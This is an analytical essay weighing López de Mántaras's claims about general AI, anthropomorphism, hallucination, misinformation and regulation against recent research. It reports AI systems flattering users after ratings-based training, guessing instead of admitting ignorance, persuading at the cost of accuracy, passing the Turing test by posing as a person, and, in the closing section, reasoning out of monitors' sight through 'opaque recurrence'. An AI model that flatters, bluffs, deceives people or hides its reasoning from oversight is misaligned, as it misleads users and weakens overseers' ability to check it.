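ARC Prize ran Astra in two main set-ups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and the best score was 99.9 per cent. With these settings and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels. The same two settings had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, as OpenAI described in *How enabling two settings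 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

López de Mántaras is right that memory made a very large difference. This kind of memory gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning, but it doesn't add a logic engine or rules written by people, so the 99.9 per cent is not evidence that Astra is neurosymbolic.

Another set-up, PRO-LONG, fits his argument better because it let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the board. This can fairly be called "neurosymbolic", since a neural network writes explicit rules and a computer carries them out. Even in games where it could only take notes, Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for writing them. One note recorded that on turn 5 the player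 was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

If Astra is neurosymbolic, OpenAI has done more or less what López de Mántaras recommends. Astra could still be general, because "neurosymbolic" describes how a system works, not how much it can do. He and Brunet expect hybrids to make up for the weaknesses of both neural and symbolic AI, so a hybrid should be a better candidate for general AI than a language model alone.

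His claim is easier to defend if he only means that a language model alone is not enough for general intelligence. Mikel Galar, a computer scientist at the Public University of Navarra, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI's new Astra model*. Galar found the ARC-AGI-3 results highly significant, but not proof of general AI. He thinks the difference between the two scores shows that people still talk about models when they increasingly work with systems made of a model, its tools and the software that manages its memory.

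López de Mántaras could therefore keep a weaker version of his 2024 thesis, that generative AI needs other components to become general. But in Astra the language model writes the programs, chooses the tools and takes the notes. If a hybrid of this kind ever becomes general, generative AI will have contributed a large part of the progress, and he will have been wrong to say "quite the opposite".

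### Chess, draughts and a day's work

The best test of generality in his own writing is the example of a chess program that can't play draughts. By that standard, Astra is not a narrow system. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the model can, among other things, lay out a circuit board, build a city scene in 3D, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return from a wage statement. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier result was 240. It did not have to be retrained between these tasks.

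ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to how quickly a human chess player picks up draughts, and other models besides Astra did well on it. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2. Some models did very badly, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 but 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's oldest set of puzzles. López de Mántaras is right to distrust a high score on a single benchmark, but the leading models did well on both.

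Language models still learn differently from people. Someone who learned draughts yesterday can play it today, but a language model normally retains what it works out about a new game only as long as the conversation or its notes last. The games are also much simpler than real life, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize itself is "not claiming that it is AGI".

A model that does many kinds of work may not do them well, and the evidence on this point is more favourable to López de Mántaras. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above Astra. By comparison, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

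Six days later, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It had given six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

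GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the index, but on Epoch AI's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. So even a scale built from many benchmarks can miss large differences in how useful a model is, which is what López de Mántaras warned of in his statement. However, the tasks came from one organisation and were held to a professional standard. Many intelligent people would also fail to meet that standard, and nobody would call their intelligence narrow because of it.

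### How far away it is

López de Mántaras writes in his book that we are still very far from general AI and that the road to it will be long and difficult. He gives no date, and he often recalls other people's failed predictions. He told an interviewer that people in the 1960s expected AI comparable to human intelligence within 15 or 20 years. His book describes the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, whose organisers thought a chosen group of scientists could make significant advances in about two months. The four participants still alive for the fiftieth anniversary admitted that AI was much harder than they had ever imagined.

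These failures are a good reason to be sceptical of confident forecasts, but they concerned very different machines, and his own record is also mixed. Language models now routinely make the inferences about Juan and the cash machine that he said in 2020 were beyond any language system.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects general AI far sooner. In August 2026 it reported that its forecasts had become only slightly shorter, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) shortened them sharply. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

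That is a much higher bar than performing a wide range of tasks, and higher than most of the disputed definitions of general AI. The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is weak support for such a short deadline. Epoch AI's results also suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that good research requires. But even if the 2027 date is five years too early, AI will still outperform the experts by the early 2030s, within a decade of the book's publication, and "very far" will be wrong.

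## Anthropomorphism, falsehood and the other harms he warns of

The harms López de Mántaras warns of can occur even if general AI never arrives. Most of them begin with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing thoughts, feelings or intentions to something because it behaves like a person. People read fluent text, imagine a mind behind it, and trust it as they would a well-informed person. This makes them less likely to notice when the text is false or when somebody is using it to manipulate them.

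### From fluent text to misplaced trust

He devoted a lecture to anthropomorphism in June 2026. The examples in its abstract, CiTIUS's *The Problem of Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, include the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He compares the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after we measure them, and he thinks a chatbot still seems to understand after we learn how it works.

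This comparison fits awkwardly with his strong faith in education. But a person who knows about the illusion can still check it with a ruler, and teaching could likewise change what people do with a chatbot's answer, even if it doesn't change how the answer feels.

Whether people trust a language model more when they attribute a mind to it depends on which mental abilities they attribute. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people what mental abilities a language model had, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings and experiences took, if anything, less. This supports López de Mántaras's worry about people seeing thought and understanding in a machine, but not the worry about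 people seeing a conscious being. The finding is also only a correlation. Some people may trust language models because the models have often been right, and such trust does harm only when it exceeds the models' accuracy.

He also thinks the field's vocabulary encourages the mistake. SMC España's *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (2026), a guide to writing about AI without anthropomorphism, quotes him as saying that attributing human abilities to models magnifies them in the eyes of investors, customers and the public. The guide points out that biologists also talk about "selfish" genes and cells that "know" when to die. That misleads nobody, but companies have designed chatbots to seem intelligent, conscious and friendly.

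### Rhetoric and the Turing test

In *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence* (2023), an article for Barcelona's city magazine (barcelona.cat), López de Mántaras blames the designers of AI systems for anthropomorphism. He says they care only about "rhetorical power", which means fooling people into believing that the system understands language as they do.

Good evidence shows that training can produce this result. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained to please them learns to tell them so. But "only" is an overstatement, because the same companies also train models on problems whose solutions a program can check, where eloquence brings no reward.

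He objects to the Turing test for a similar reason, since he thinks it mostly measures the ability to deceive. He explains in his book that Turing adapted the test from a parlour game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has five minutes to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. In the test, a computer takes the man's place and wins if the interrogator can't identify it with more than 70 per cent certainty. In the Spanish edition, published in September 2024, he writes that no program had passed.

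Six months later, a program passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had 284 students and online recruits play a three-way version. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some games, the researchers told the program to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang.

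| Program | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Interrogators therefore picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. If the book's 70 per cent refers to the share of correct identifications, GPT-4.5 passed even without the character, because interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time in that condition.

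His claim that no program has passed the Turing test is out of date, but his claim about deception still holds, and the study is some of the best evidence for it. GPT-4.5 doubled its score by acting shy and using slang, which can't have made it more intelligent. ELIZA, which follows a few simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o.

### Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Next-word prediction makes such statements likely. For example, when somebody asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist, the model has learned from many texts that a date follows this sort of question. If the scientist's birthday appeared at most once in the training data, there is no pattern to learn, so many dates are about equally probable and the model outputs one of them. The answer sounds confident because people who write down birthdays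 seldom hedge.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives the main recent explanation of why later training hasn't eliminated this. They show that we should expect some errors after the initial training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They attribute the persistence of errors to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is always better than admitting ignorance.

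They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. Guessing then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, if p > t.

When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

OpenAI's results on a test of short factual questions show how much a model can reduce its errors by declining to answer. Its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and declined 52 per cent, so it answered only 26 per cent wrongly, about a third as many as o4-mini.

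Error rates vary widely depending on what counts as an error. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 4.2 per cent. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to news questions and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. But news is a hard subject for a model trained on older text, and the journalists also counted missing and misleading sources. They found major inaccuracies in 20 per cent of answers, and models have improved since.

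López de Mántaras and Brunet write that the error rate of an AI system is never zero. They don't think this matters much in translation, where somebody can correct the result, or in advertising, which only has to work on average. In medical diagnosis, surveillance and military uses, they want an expert to check the output and take responsibility for the decision. That is sensible, but checking gets harder to sustain as the systems improve, because a doctor who finds a mistake in only one of every three hundred answers may well stop looking.

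### The new materials in Nature

López de Mántaras thinks the lack of understanding also damages science, and tells researchers to use AI "as a tool, not an oracle". His 2024 slides give the example of two *Nature* papers from late 2023, which he says claimed that AI had discovered more than 2.2 million new materials and that an automated laboratory had made 41 of them. He says critics quickly discredited both claims, finding that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest already known, and that a sample of 250 compounds from the longer list was mostly junk.

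His account closely follows *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. His account is right about the laboratory. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined all the products and concluded that none was new. The laboratory's software had misread X-ray measurements. It had also looked for crystals in which each element has its own fixed place. But in many cases the laboratory had probably made a known material in which two elements share places at random, as an experienced chemist would have suspected.

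He is too harsh on the long list. It came from a separate Google DeepMind project, which predicted 2.2 million structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. That is a severe judgement on the publicity, but a compound can be real without being useful. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time DeepMind's paper appeared.

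The example also has little to do with ChatGPT, because the DeepMind program was a network specialised in crystals, the kind of specific AI that López de Mántaras prefers to chatbots.

### Counterfeit people and lost trust

On misinformation, López de Mántaras relies on Daniel Dennett, who argued that making counterfeit people is at least as serious as making counterfeit money, because a society that can't tell real people from fake ones would no longer be a society. Dennett blamed the makers, since a fake person can't be held to account. López de Mántaras's slides also include a passage from Dennett's memoir *I've Been Thinking* that describes AI as a source of "mental viruses" that could destroy civilisations by destroying trust, testimony and evidence.

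The scale has so far been smaller than that. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, studied AI-made content from that year's elections around the world. In half the cases they found no intent to deceive. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, and it was harder to get people to believe something they weren't already inclined to believe.

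Chatbots may change that second part. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is close to what López de Mántaras means by rhetorical power. The study's participants had agreed to take part, though, and presumably paid more attention than voters usually do.

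Dennett feared that people would stop believing real evidence, so counting fakes doesn't settle whether he was right. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this fear in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true written report of a scandal as misinformation won back some support, but the same excuse mostly failed when the evidence was a video. So people still trusted video at the time, when convincing fake video was not yet cheap and common.

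### Writing and thinking

Forgenex quotes López de Mántaras as saying that "writing is thinking", and that anyone who delegates writing to ChatGPT delegates the ability to think. In his slides, he argues that writing generates ideas we wouldn't otherwise have, so people who write much less may develop their general mental abilities less. He compares a student who uses ChatGPT to someone who cheats at solitaire.

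In the best-known study on the subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of a small sample of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Activity was least connected across brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't quote correctly from the essay they had just handed in, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This shows that they took in little of what they had submitted, but the study doesn't show the lasting loss of ability that López de Mántaras fears.

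A much larger experiment did measure what students learned, though in mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with the help of teachers. Compared with the pupils without AI, this group did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam.

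López de Mántaras is therefore right that delegation can get in the way of learning, but how students use the tool matters a great deal. His own advice to teachers allows for this, since the two exercises he suggests leave the thinking to the student. In one, students generate texts with ChatGPT and then criticise them in class. In the other, they learn to ask more precise questions, because good answers need good questions.

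He also recommends pencil and paper, citing research suggesting that people learn and remember better when they write by hand. Those studies compare handwriting with keyboards, screens and videos, so they aren't evidence against chatbots in particular.

### Why he ranks other dangers above superintelligence

In the barcelona.cat article, López de Mántaras lists the real problems with AI as privacy, manipulation, mass surveillance, autonomous systems (especially weapons), overconfidence in AI, biased algorithms, decisions nobody can justify, and the excessive power of a few companies. He writes that the danger is not a future superintelligence.

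López de Mántaras had given his reasons most fully in 2022. He argued that surveillance is a danger because search engines, recommendation systems and phone assistants hold information about people's habits and tastes, and can even infer what they think and feel. He objected to autonomous weapons because the laws of war require judgements that machines can hardly make, such as whether a fighter is attacking or surrendering and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. His further objection, which no technical progress can refute, was that even a machine able to make these judgements should not decide to kill, because leaving that decision to a machine would be an affront to human dignity.

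His main example of bias is less well supported. He wrote that COMPAS, a program American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, gave Black people twice the probability of reoffending that it gave white people, and that the bias had to be corrected. The example comes from a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among defendants who did *not* reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that made the program rejected the charge of bias, because defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. According to the headline of the newspaper article he cites for the example, the bias is "actually not that clear".

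He ranks superintelligence below these harms partly because they exist already. He also thinks that the fear of it rests on anthropomorphism, and that machines have no intentions of their own. With Brunet he writes that those who want to control us will be particular people, not machines. Finally, he thinks talk of doom serves the companies. At a briefing in September 2026, reported in SMC España's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), he summed up such talk as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* reports that he and the two other experts there called it a smokescreen, and wanted people to call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes".

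Dealing with present harms first is reasonable, but it doesn't make a later harm less likely. The marketing argument has the same weakness it had against Astra, since a company can profit from a true warning. It also doesn't apply to everyone who gives the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

The evidence is against the claim about distraction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to people in the United States and Britain, in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Politicians with limited time might still behave differently.

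His 2022 article also contains a good argument for the fear of superintelligence, which he dismisses. He writes that AI, however sophisticated it becomes, will remain alien to human needs and values, and that no machine should therefore ever make decisions with complete autonomy. People who fear superintelligence are worried about a very capable system that doesn't share human values.

### Regulation, education and smaller companies

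López de Mántaras wants authorities to certify algorithms before use, as they do food and medicines, and to ban the most dangerous applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He complains in his slides that the European Union's AI Act ignores these weapons. The Act does exempt systems used only for military purposes. In the interview that Forgenex adapted, he also accuses the EU of giving in to lobbyists by delaying the law until 2027. The delay applies to important rules on high-risk systems, but the law's bans on certain practices have been in force since February 2025.

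He and Brunet admit that rules can't stop every malicious user, so he also wants better education. Engineers and scientists should study ethics, young people should study more humanities, and citizens and politicians should learn what AI can and can't do.

His most drastic proposal is for governments to break up the big technology companies. This would address his worry that a business that relies on OpenAI's tools to develop its software must pay whatever OpenAI charges, and may be unable to work if the service fails. But a break-up could also lead to more exaggerated claims about AI, which López de Mántaras and Brunet blame on companies competing for a very lucrative market, because it would create more competitors.

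At the September briefing he said that slowing AI down was not enough. SMC España reports that he wants to redirect it towards systems that are more specific, transparent, robust, controllable and useful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A specific system is easier to test than a chatbot, but it isn't necessarily safer. Facial recognition, autonomous weapons and programs like COMPAS are specific systems too.

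### Systems that are harder to monitor

López de Mántaras ends his statement on GPT-6 Astra by warning that the more capable a system is of acting autonomously, the harder it can be to find out what it is doing. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, and he calls this "not good news".

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, so a person or another program can check them for signs of trouble. Astra uses a technique called "opaque recurrence", which, as Science Media Centre Spain explains, lets it work outside this step-by-step sequence. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write out. López de Mántaras adds that security teams, including those at the research group Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, see this as a dangerous step backwards for transparency and accountability. The institute reported in *How AI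 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

This concern doesn't require Astra to understand anything. At the September briefing, Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, said that the systems are already dangerous because they can behave in harmful ways that nobody foresaw. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it knows what a hospital is. Autonomous weapons, which have been near the top of López de Mántaras's list since 2022, can likewise find and kill people without understanding what killing is.

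If competence without comprehension is enough to make today's systems dangerous, more competent systems could be more dangerous. López de Mántaras can still argue that superintelligence is far off, or that other harms are more urgent. But he can't dismiss it on the grounds that machines have no understanding or intentions, because he rightly doesn't accept that as a reason to stop worrying about Astra.
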